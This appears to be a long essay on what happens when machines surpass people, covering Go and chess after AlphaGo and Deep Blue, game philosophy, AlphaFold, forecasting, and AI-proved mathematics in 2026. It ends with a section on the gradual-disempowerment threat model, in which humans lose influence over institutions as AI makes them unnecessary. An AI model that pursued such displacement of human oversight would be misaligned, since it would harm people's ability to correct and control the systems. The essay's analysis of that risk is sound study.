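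Debarre had believed, as many did, that top professionals were not far from perfect play. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a memoir by a Korean amateur, recalls that Lee and the great master Go Seigen both thought two handicap stones would make an even game against the God of Go, a perfect player. Most professionals still lose to the program FineArt with two stones, and a perfect player would be stronger than FineArt, so the right number is probably three or four. The masters had overestimated themselves by only a stone or two, a small error for a guess that nobody could test. Even so, the memoir's author, then a philosophy student, walked out into Seoul after the first game feeling that the world had ended. He came to doubt the value of all the moves he had played, because individual style now looked like mere bias. He still plays, and ten years later he thinks the community overreacted.

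The largest set of interviews is in *The future came first* (2025), a book by the Korean novelist and journalist Chang Kang-myoung, who spoke to 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts. According to Librairie Coréenne's page on the book, the professionals kept their jobs but lost authority and pride. Many had thought of themselves as the highest authorities on Go and then had to unlearn what they knew. Some welcomed the change, especially those who had started late or had lacked access to the best players' knowledge.

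Chang asked what "human Go" would now mean. The answers were about mistakes, visible emotions and the stories around a game, none of which, he notes, has to do with excellence. He fears that novelists will end up in the same position, valued for their life stories because machines write better sentences. He also argues that people can't simply decide for themselves whether to use AI, because if everyone else uses it, the values a non-user was pursuing change anyway. Go supports his argument. A professional who wanted to explore openings alone after 2017 could have done so, but would have lost to opponents who had looked up the answers, and would have impressed nobody with a discovery that KataGo displays in seconds.

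Chang wrote the book to make an argument, and the summary doesn't give the number of players who held each view. His interviews are good evidence that losses of this kind happened, but they can't show how common those losses were.

### Kasparov and the predictions of 1997

When Deep Blue played Kasparov, some observers expected a machine's victory to lower people's opinion of themselves. Morris quotes Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as saying that advances in computing were "taking away from the complexity of what we really are". The Washington Post joked that Kasparov's defeat was a wonderful opportunity for "collective self-loathing".

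In his 1979 book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1996 he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, since it is possible to play chess without deep thought, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

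The collective self-loathing never came, and chess prospered. That refutes the people who thought the game would shrink, but not Hofstadter, who was worried about what chess reveals about the mind. He compared computer chess to flying without flapping wings, which is close to what many players came to believe, that a machine can reach the same result without doing what they do.

Before his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, Kasparov called it, to some extent, a defence of the whole human race. After losing the second, he accused IBM of cheating. He remained the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005, giving politics and a lack of goals left in chess as his reasons. In 2010 he wrote in the New York Review of Books that Deep Blue had been about as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. In his 2017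 book *Deep Thinking*, he urged people to welcome intelligent machines, and in 2018 he was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic style like his own.

In 1997 people predicted that chess players would come to doubt the worth of their game. That reaction came twenty years later in Go, when Lee doubted whether his art had ever been worth much. One likely reason is how each machine won. Deep Blue was best at calculation, so a grandmaster could lose to it and still believe that only people had intuition. Go players had expected a program to be strong late in the game, where calculation matters, but AlphaGo was stronger early on, in the part they considered creative. AlphaZero showed the same kind of strength in chess in 2017, but by then chess players had lived with engines for decades, and in 2019 Carlsen named AlphaZero among the heroes who had recently influenced him. The explanation fits these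 famous cases, but they involve only a handful of champions, whose reactions may simply have differed because of temperament.

### Chosen obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he explained that every game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the rules, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so golfers may not carry the ball to the hole by hand. Players accept the rules only because they make the activity possible.

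By this definition, a player loses nothing when a machine plays better. An engine is one more efficient method that the rules forbid, like carrying the golf ball. This explains why banning engines during games was enough to keep chess going, and why Gukesh could want the title so badly. Preparation is harder to account for, because the rules allow engines at home. For the first twenty moves of many games, the obstacle is now remembering good moves rather than finding them. This is still a game in Suits' sense, but it is partly a different one, and someone may reasonably have preferred the old one.

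A stronger objection is that Lee never thought he was only playing a game. "Go has become a mind sport," he told Kim, and said that players before AI had sought something greater. He believed he was discovering things. Suits saw this problem. His book imagines a utopia in which nobody needs to work and anyone can look up the answers to scientific questions. People could still do science there, much as one does a crossword without turning to the solution. But the Grasshopper, the book's hero, foresees that many of them would find life worthless if they knew they were only playing games, and would persuade themselves that the old problems still needed solving. Suits can show that play remains possible after machines have surpassed us, but not that it would satisfy someone who wanted to find out something new.

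### Goods that belong to a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) distinguishes between external and internal goods, which helps describe what Lee wanted. MacIntyre imagines giving a child sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. While the child wants only sweets, it has every reason to cheat if it can. In time it may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, which MacIntyre describes as a special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. Cheating would then deprive the child of what it enjoys. Sweets, money and fame are external goods. People can get them in other ways, and when one person has more, there is usually less for others. Internal goods are available only to those who take part, and when somebody advances the practice, everyone in it benefits.

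On MacIntyre's view, fame for being the best is an external good, so being surpassed by machines mostly deprives players of something secondary. Skill, imagination and a hard fight between equals are still available. But MacIntyre also thinks that practitioners extend their practice over generations, raising its standards and changing their idea of what it is for. Lee expressed this ambition when he spoke of presenting a new paradigm. If engines now make most of the advances, at least in openings, players have lost part of an internal good. Lee's complaint is therefore more serious on MacIntyre's account than on Suits's.

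The main difficulty with MacIntyre's theory is that it relies on experienced practitioners to say what the internal goods are, and they disagree. Another commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* quotes an essay by a top chess player who insists that "the goal of playing chess is to win chess games," not to create art or display understanding. Lee would say that the player has missed the point of a great game. The player might answer that Lee mistook the customs of his youth for the essence of Go. Both have the experience MacIntyre requires, and his theory gives no way to choose between them.

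### Achievement and difficulty

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) examines the value of doing something hard. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person brings about competently. Difficulty depends on how much effort the person has to make, not on how easy the task is for somebody or something else, so climbing a mountain is no less an achievement if a helicopter could land on top.

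It follows that Shin's wins over KataGo were achievements, and so is an amateur's first win against a stronger neighbour. Bradford's condition of competence also helps explain what is wrong with an answer key. To bring about a result competently, people need some understanding of how their actions produce it. Memorising engine moves without knowing what they are for takes hard work and is an achievement of a kind, but the good opening that results is less fully the player's own.

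But effort alone seems a poor guide to value. Suppose a player refuses all engines and, after ten years of study, discovers a corner sequence that KataGo would have shown in a second. By Bradford's standard, this achieves as much as the same discovery would have in 1990. Most people would feel that something is missing. The 1990 discovery would have given other players something they lacked, which Lee said was what he lived for. One could reply that the later player's effort is just as valuable in itself and only the benefit to others has gone. That seems right to me as a description, but it means that being surpassed by machines can take away a large part of what made the effort worthwhile.

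The three philosophers and the players broadly agree about enjoyment and company. Two people can still play a hard game against each other even though machines are stronger. They can spoil it by cheating, or by consulting an engine after the game instead of talking to each other as they used to. A commenter on the same essay recalled that students at a Go school turned to engines, although the commenter found that engines could not replace the exchange between players. Players can also learn the truth about the game more easily than ever, if they don't mind that a machine found it first.

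### Who gets interviewed

People who left the profession quietly are hard to find, so interviews can greatly understate how many players stopped finding the game meaningful. Suppose 20 of 100 professionals quit for that reason. If interviewers reach half of those who stayed but only one in ten of those who left, they will speak to 40 who stayed and two who quit. Fewer than 5% of their sample will report the loss, although 20% of the professionals experienced it. Chang included former professionals, which helps, but a retired player willing to talk to a writer may still differ from one who wants nothing more to do with Go.

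Fame skews the evidence the other way. Lee has probably given more interviews about losing to a machine than anyone alive, so a reader who counted articles would think his reaction typical. His older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, was shocked by the match too, but he still competes and trains with AI. He gets only a few lines in the New York Times interview. Champions are also the people most likely to have built their lives on being the best or on leading others.

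Many of Lee's statements come from sponsored events. Besides Google's anniversary in 2024, he appeared in March 2026 in Hassabis's post marking ten years of AlphaGo, and with an AI company at an event that 위키트리 described as a move "from confrontation to cooperation". In July he told a business forum that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans, according to *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026). The August interview promoted a conference that the newspaper was co-hosting. Organisers of such events want a hopeful message, and at least one claim made for them looks doubtful. According to the Google post, Lee said that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, but the match brought the game no lasting growth there.

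Sponsorship doesn't explain everything he said, since he complained of alienation even in an interview with Google. His gloomier remarks therefore deserve somewhat more weight, but they come from one man speaking years after the event. Interviewers could learn more by asking the same players in private every few years, starting from the professional associations' lists of members who resigned.

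## Fields where the result matters more than the contest

Chess federations could ban engines during games without depriving anyone of anything, because nobody outside the game needed the moves. But a medical researcher who needs to know the shape of a protein wants the right answer, and doesn't care whether a person or a program worked it out.

A separable product is a result whose value does not depend on a person having produced it. One test is to imagine telling its users that it came from a machine. Spectators who learned that Caruana had followed an engine through an earpiece would feel cheated, even if his moves were better than usual. An engineer who learned that AI had proved a theorem she relies on would only want to know whether the proof was correct.

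A field whose results are useful apart from the people who produce them can't protect its experts the way chess did. If mathematicians kept AI-generated theorems out of their journals, everyone who could have used them would lose out, and companies could publish them elsewhere anyway. But mathematicians may also gain more than chess players did from being surpassed, because a machine can answer a question they have spent years on, and other people can then use the answer.

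### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can find the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but a single structure may take months or years. Since 1994, researchers who predict shapes by computer have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

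To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the experimental structure and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is about the width of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction scores 80 if 55% of its amino acids are within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with an experiment.

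DeepMind first entered in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold and won. The hardest part of the contest had 43 targets that resembled no known structure. AlphaFold produced good models of 24 of them, and the next best method produced good models of 14. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 over all targets. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the entries, told *Nature* that AlphaFold's prediction had given his group a structure in half an hour, after they had spent a decade trying to determine it.

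Mohammed AlQuraishi was working on the same problem at Harvard Medical School. In a December 2018 blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"*, he wrote that he and other academics at the meeting felt existential worry. He thought the result was an indictment of academic science, because a small team of newcomers had beaten dozens of groups that had worked on the problem for decades. He criticized the drug companies even more harshly, because they had far more to gain from solving it. After the 2020 contest, he told *Nature* that many researchers would probably leave the field because its core problem had arguably been solved.

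In 2022 the CASP organisers changed the contest, dropping some old categories and adding others, such as RNA structures and the way small molecules bind to proteins. AlQuraishi moved to Columbia University, where his group helped build OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold that other researchers can retrain. Its role is similar to that of the open Go engines that followed AlphaGo.

Experimenters lost much less than the prediction specialists, because they could use the predictions in their own work. One group fitted predicted protein structures into microscope images of the nuclear pore, the assembly that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. In 2022 the group published a model of more than 90% of the pore's scaffold. Experimenters still have much to find out about proteins that switch between several shapes and about the effects of small mutations, where AlphaFold is weaker.

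They have also kept producing structures. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, still adds more than 10,000 a year. In an analysis that DeepMind publicised in 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more often unlike any known structure. The most ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, so part of the difference could be due to the laboratories rather than the tool.

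AlphaFold surpassed people in a slightly different way from AlphaGo. The specialists it beat were predicting protein structures with programs they had designed themselves, rather than relying on intuition as Go players do.

### Forecasts

A forecast is useful if it is accurate, whoever made it. AFP reported in October 2026 that an AI system had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and that another had come second. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate comparison, on questions from May to August 2026, in which a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

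Machines have therefore not surpassed the best forecasters the way they surpassed chess players, since neither side reliably beats the other. Forecasters may still lose their jobs. Grandmasters kept their audience even though engines were far stronger, but a client who only wants accurate forecasts could switch to a bot as soon as it is equally good and cheaper.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

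In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good. His assessment, quoted in Willison (2025), was out of date within a year.

Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow are theorists who share the blog Computational Complexity. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts a conversation on 1 September 2026 in which Gasarch told Fortnow he would write about AI once it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. They agreed that this might not happen for a while, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems a week later.

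| Date in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Fermat's Last Theorem, formal version of a known proof | Internal Anthropic model |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about fluids | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, on the distribution of primes | Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic models |
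| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture (false), sunflower conjecture (true) and others | OpenAI |

The day after the October release, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that there were about 4,000 problems and that the model was prompted only once on most of them. It solved 372, or about 9.3%.

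A mathematician who settled even a handful of such problems would be famous, so the low rate is no reason to doubt that machines have surpassed people at settling well-known, precisely stated questions. But people chose the questions, and the results don't show how well a machine would choose them.

### Who checks a proof

When a mathematician submits a proof to a journal, the editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to judge whether the proof is correct and whether the result is new and important. They can't always check a long proof completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain he was right but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project that finished a computer-checked proof in 2014.

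Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the best-known program for checking proofs this way. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows, using the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

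Fortnow anticipated some of this in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). He expected software would soon verify well-written proofs, leaving referees more time to decide whether a theorem deserved publication. He thought journals might eventually refuse papers without machine-verified proofs.

Many theorists already defer to software on whether a proof is correct. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says she has not looked at the proof of one November result but believes it because it has a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that such certificates go considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

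He is right about the ordinary standard. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues checked one of the longest proofs in mathematics, which about a hundred people had written over several decades. The check took 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found an issue in a published argument for one of the component theorems and had to use a different one.

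A machine-checked proof has a different kind of authority from a chess engine's evaluation. An engine both finds the best move and evaluates it, and its evaluation is only an estimate. In mathematics, a model finds the proof and a separate program checks it. Anyone can run the checker without trusting the company that built the model. The closest equivalent in chess is the complete tables for endings with few pieces, which cover only a small part of the game.

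### What people still have to check

Lean can check that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this is the theorem the reader had in mind. That depends on how the theorem and its definitions are worded. For example, a sample on Lean's website defines a number n as prime if 1 < n and no number between 1 and n divides it, and then proves that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor.

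If the programmer forgot the condition 1 < n, the definition would count 1 as prime, because there are no whole numbers between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides everything, Lean would accept a one-line proof that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. The proof would be valid and the theorem would read the same in English, but it would be trivial. A research theorem may rest on hundreds of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake.

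Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. He expects people to eventually read the proofs, repair them where necessary and get better at translating theorems into Lean, all of which will take time.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) takes up the same question on a blog run by the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a long-standing advocate of Lean. The post explains that Lean code is important evidence, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first, and nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers. Lean had also recently had a bug that could let a false proof through.

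About 45% of those papers came with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a figure from the Xena post that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers contains a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw the file and checked no further would have wrongly believed that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

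The remaining 400 or so papers had no Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of them, less than 1%, over a sign error. That is a minimum for the share with errors, since hardly anyone had read the rest. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs could have issues.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, goes further than trusting Lean. He says his working assumption is that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. This is a sensible bet given the companies' record, but like mathematicians' trust in famous colleagues, it relies on the author's reputation, which proof checkers are meant to make unnecessary.

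Some obviously true statements are hard to translate into Lean. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow examines a short proof from his own field and finds that its difficult part, an argument about probability, is fairly easy to translate. A harder step to translate is one he had always thought too obvious to mention, that a computer can combine a few simple operations quickly. He offers this as a reason why one of the October results had no formal proof, though OpenAI posted one while he was still drafting the piece.

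Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, fear that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage. Their warning deserves attention because they are Lean experts and generally optimistic about AI. One plausible danger is that a clumsy definition becomes harder to replace as more proofs depend on it. Choosing good definitions requires judging what mathematicians will want to do next, and Lean's kernel only checks that proofs are correct.

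Individual mathematicians can now also use the software on their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check a paper. Buzzard says in his introduction to the post that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

When Fortnow started graduate school in 1985, his advisor, Michael Sipser, gave him a difficult handwritten proof to read. He spent many hours checking every step until he was satisfied. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague found a different proof.

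In October 2026 the whole field was in the position Fortnow had been in in 1985, with hundreds of proofs that software had checked but hardly anyone could explain. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently almost none of them was yet understood by anyone. One result was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is impractical to compute even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

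Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it introduced a strange new code where she still suspects a more natural one would do. She asked OpenAI's public model Astra what the central construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

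Fortnow considers some of the complaints unfair, because people wrote obscure proofs too. He gave up on fully understanding several famous ones, even after hearing their authors explain them, and trusted that somebody else had read them. Now he can ask an AI model to help him with a difficult step. He had Anthropic's Claude write a more readable version of the Unique Games proof, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

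KataGo doesn't explain its moves to Go players, whereas a language model can answer questions about a proof in words. Its answers may be wrong, but the reader can check them against the proof. Mathematicians could therefore come to understand their machines' results faster than Go professionals did.

Letovsky, who wrote a thesis on how programmers understand software, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that some of what he learned carries over to mathematics. Programmers constantly have to work with correct code they did not write. The comparison is promising, but a programmer can often get by with knowing what a piece of code does, while many mathematicians care most about why a theorem is true.

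Readers can learn from a clear explanation whoever wrote it, but they have to do the understanding themselves. Aaronson expects that people may need years to understand the new solutions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) mentions that one specialist, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study the November results on optimization.

Sophie Huiberts's post on the Hirsch conjecture shows another kind of work that remains. Linear programming means finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products from a fixed stock of materials. The limits define a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. OpenAI's model found shapes in which some pairs of corners have no such path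 between them.

Huiberts explains that this hardly matters in practice. The smallest such shape has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number she got by asking an AI. Real programs also shift the limits slightly instead of walking exactly from corner to corner, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a method of this kind runs in reasonable time. Together, the two results prove that the shifting helps. She could see this without reading the proof because she knew what people use the theorem for.

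### Credit when a model had the ideas

A mathematical paper has always both reported a theorem and given evidence of its author's ability. Universities rely on that evidence when they award doctorates and choose professors. AI has made papers much weaker evidence of ability, but the theorems are as useful as before because their usefulness doesn't depend on who proved them.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Theorists had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson quotes their frank statement that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument and then simplified it. Their paper helps readers, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have found the method themselves.

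Gasarch imagines getting AI to prove P ≠ NP, rewriting the proof so that people could read it, and submitting it with an honest account of his part. He asks whether a conference should accept it and whether he should get the million-dollar prize, but he doesn't answer. In ordinary collaborations he doesn't want to work out who did what, and he expects to feel the same about working with AI.

In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If he is right, a thesis can still contain something worth knowing, but it no longer shows that its author has years of training.

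Appointment committees still have to make decisions, but Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, finds problems with all the usual evidence. Counting papers was already a bad practice, and AI makes papers easier to write. Authors often disclose how they used AI, but they will word the disclosures more carefully once careers depend on them. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. He also wonders whether committees would be rewarding skill at prompting and access to the more expensive models.

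He recommends a statement on hiring from a group of theory faculty. It advises departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and to test thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Departments would then assess the candidate more than the work. Chess has a similar rule, under which players may prepare with an engine but must play without one. The proposal also favours people who had time to publish before July 2026 over students who were just starting.

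In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants institutions to announce immediately which activities they will reward. A student choosing a project has to guess what a committee will value in several years, so even an imperfect answer would help.

For now, people still want to be first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Buzzard had been writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for years when an Anthropic model finished one first. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulates the company and points out that it formalized an argument from 1995, while he is working on a more modern one. His project therefore still has something to add, but it will no longer be the first formal proof of the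 theorem.

People who mainly wanted the answer took it better when a machine found it. Someone who asks a good question also keeps the credit for asking it, whoever finds the answer. Gil Kalai had posed two problems for large online collaborations, in 2010 and 2015, and neither was solved. OpenAI settled both on the same day, and Kalai wrote that he was especially happy about the progress on one of them. When AI proved a conjecture that bears Aaronson's name, he joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that his prediction was right, so readers should listen to him more.

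Moshkovitz had more to lose, since she had hoped to prove the Unique Games Conjecture herself. Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once. She had at least been right that the conjecture was true when many colleagues doubted it. Everyone else who cared about precisely stated problems was also now in the same position.

These views come from a few people who like to write in public, most of whom have permanent jobs, so they can't show what the profession as a whole thinks. Students and people on short contracts probably have more reason to worry.

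### Which problems to work on

Mathematicians used to choose problems partly by judging what other people could solve, which is now very hard to do. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He had not imagined that it would soon find the proofs itself, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

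He makes an exception for P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled, and advises readers not to expect a solution soon. Aaronson disagrees, and after the November results he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

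Both had just seen the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant of a large table can be computed with a shortcut. The theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, for a computer that can only add and multiply. Theorists had long seen proving this as practice for the harder problem of proving P ≠ NP.

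In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow argues that the step from VP ≠ VNP to P ≠ NP is still enormous, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than machines that only add and multiply. For example, a computer can test whether an algebraic formula is always zero by plugging in random numbers. Nobody knows a similar trick for testing whether a logical formula can ever be true. His technical point is sound, but it shows only that this proof doesn't extend easily to P ≠ NP. It doesn't rule out a model finding another method, and methods are what the theorists failed to foresee in 2026.

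The same proof casts doubt on Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running research programme that applies advanced geometry to P versus NP. The programme's first target was the difference between the determinant and the permanent, but Anthropic's proof used essentially none of its geometry. Fortnow says he can't tell what this means for the programme's future. Some mathematicians will go on with it because they find the geometry interesting in itself, but a student who joined mainly to settle the question would have to reconsider.

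Gasarch looks further ahead and imagines that within ten years AI has proved everything within reach of known techniques. People might then devise new techniques, or they might have lost the ability because they had relied on AI too much. He thinks AI might also learn to devise them. Moshkovitz describes a better outcome, a mathematical world that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas. That world would suit people who like deciding what to study, which is part of authority over ends. It would offer less to those whose gift was getting through hard proofs that someone else had proposed.

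### Models that outsiders can't use

Go professionals improved little from watching AlphaGo and much more once they could run an engine at home. Mathematicians' access to AI falls between these two. The models behind the October manuscripts and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were unreleased, so outsiders could not try them on other problems or see where they failed. But the companies published the proofs, Lean is free, and weaker public models can help people read the results. Khanna and his colleagues got their main ideas from a model that anyone could pay to use.

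Gasarch compares the situation with 1997, when an ordinary person couldn't buy a computer that played as well as Deep Blue. Today a free program can beat the world champion, and he asks whether the same will happen with proofs. He adds that companies may lose interest because mathematicians are a small market. According to press reports he cites, OpenAI had spent about $15 million, and it then said it would not try to collect the $1 million prize for the Millennium problem. It has since promised $5 million for an initiative to help mathematicians examine and build on AI results.

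Mathematicians themselves worry, among other things, about depending on the companies. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) reports that 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days in October. One of their five working groups dealt with open-source tools and another with relations between universities and AI laboratories.

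### Students and jobs

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in the fall of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. The two-year drop was 18%, which implies a fall of about 7% the year before. Graduate enrolment fell 27% in two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a shortage of young people can't explain the decline.

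Press coverage links the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. This is an inference from the timing, since enrolment counts don't record students' reasons. It is plausible for undergraduates, who can see how recent graduates are doing. Changes in visa policy could explain part of the larger fall in graduate programmes, which depend heavily on foreign students. The mathematical results of October and November can't have contributed, because they appeared after students had enrolled.

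In *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow links falling enrolment to the shrinking job market for graduates. He would have expected demand for professors to collapse too, but quite a few departments were advertising several posts, perhaps because they were setting up AI degrees. Most of the hiring was at universities with healthy finances, so he thinks the strongest theory students will still find good positions and the next tier will struggle more than before. He advises them all to discuss AI in their research and teaching statements, because departments will need people to teach the new courses.

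## What the cases can show about gradual disempowerment

Machines have surpassed chess players, protein modellers and mathematicians one field at a time, while people kept running everything around those fields. Some researchers ask what would happen if AI surpassed people at most kinds of work. Among other things, they worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions as those institutions come to need them less, without a sudden takeover.

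Human agency here means the ability to set aims and to have those aims shape what happens. People can keep setting aims that no longer have any effect. Suppose a town's voters elect a mayor who promised to make building permits easier to get, and the permit office carries on as before. The voters can still vote, but they have no agency over permits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It warns that people could lose this ability while keeping formal authority.

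### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument. It has four main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards whoever reduces it further.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another.

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, though less visibly, because institutions can't run without their work. Firms pay wages, and workers spend them, so firms make what workers want. By the paper's figures, consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and labour had received about 60% of national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to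 cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Even harmful ideas used to need people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, summed up this premise in an interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

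Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. If it does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers will have few tasks to move to.

Competition then puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. A firm whose managers review every decision will lose business to a faster rival that lets AI decide, and governments face the same pressure from other governments. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process inside government, where officials come to see human deliberation as a burden and delegate more, until nobody has enough practice to challenge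 the system's decisions.

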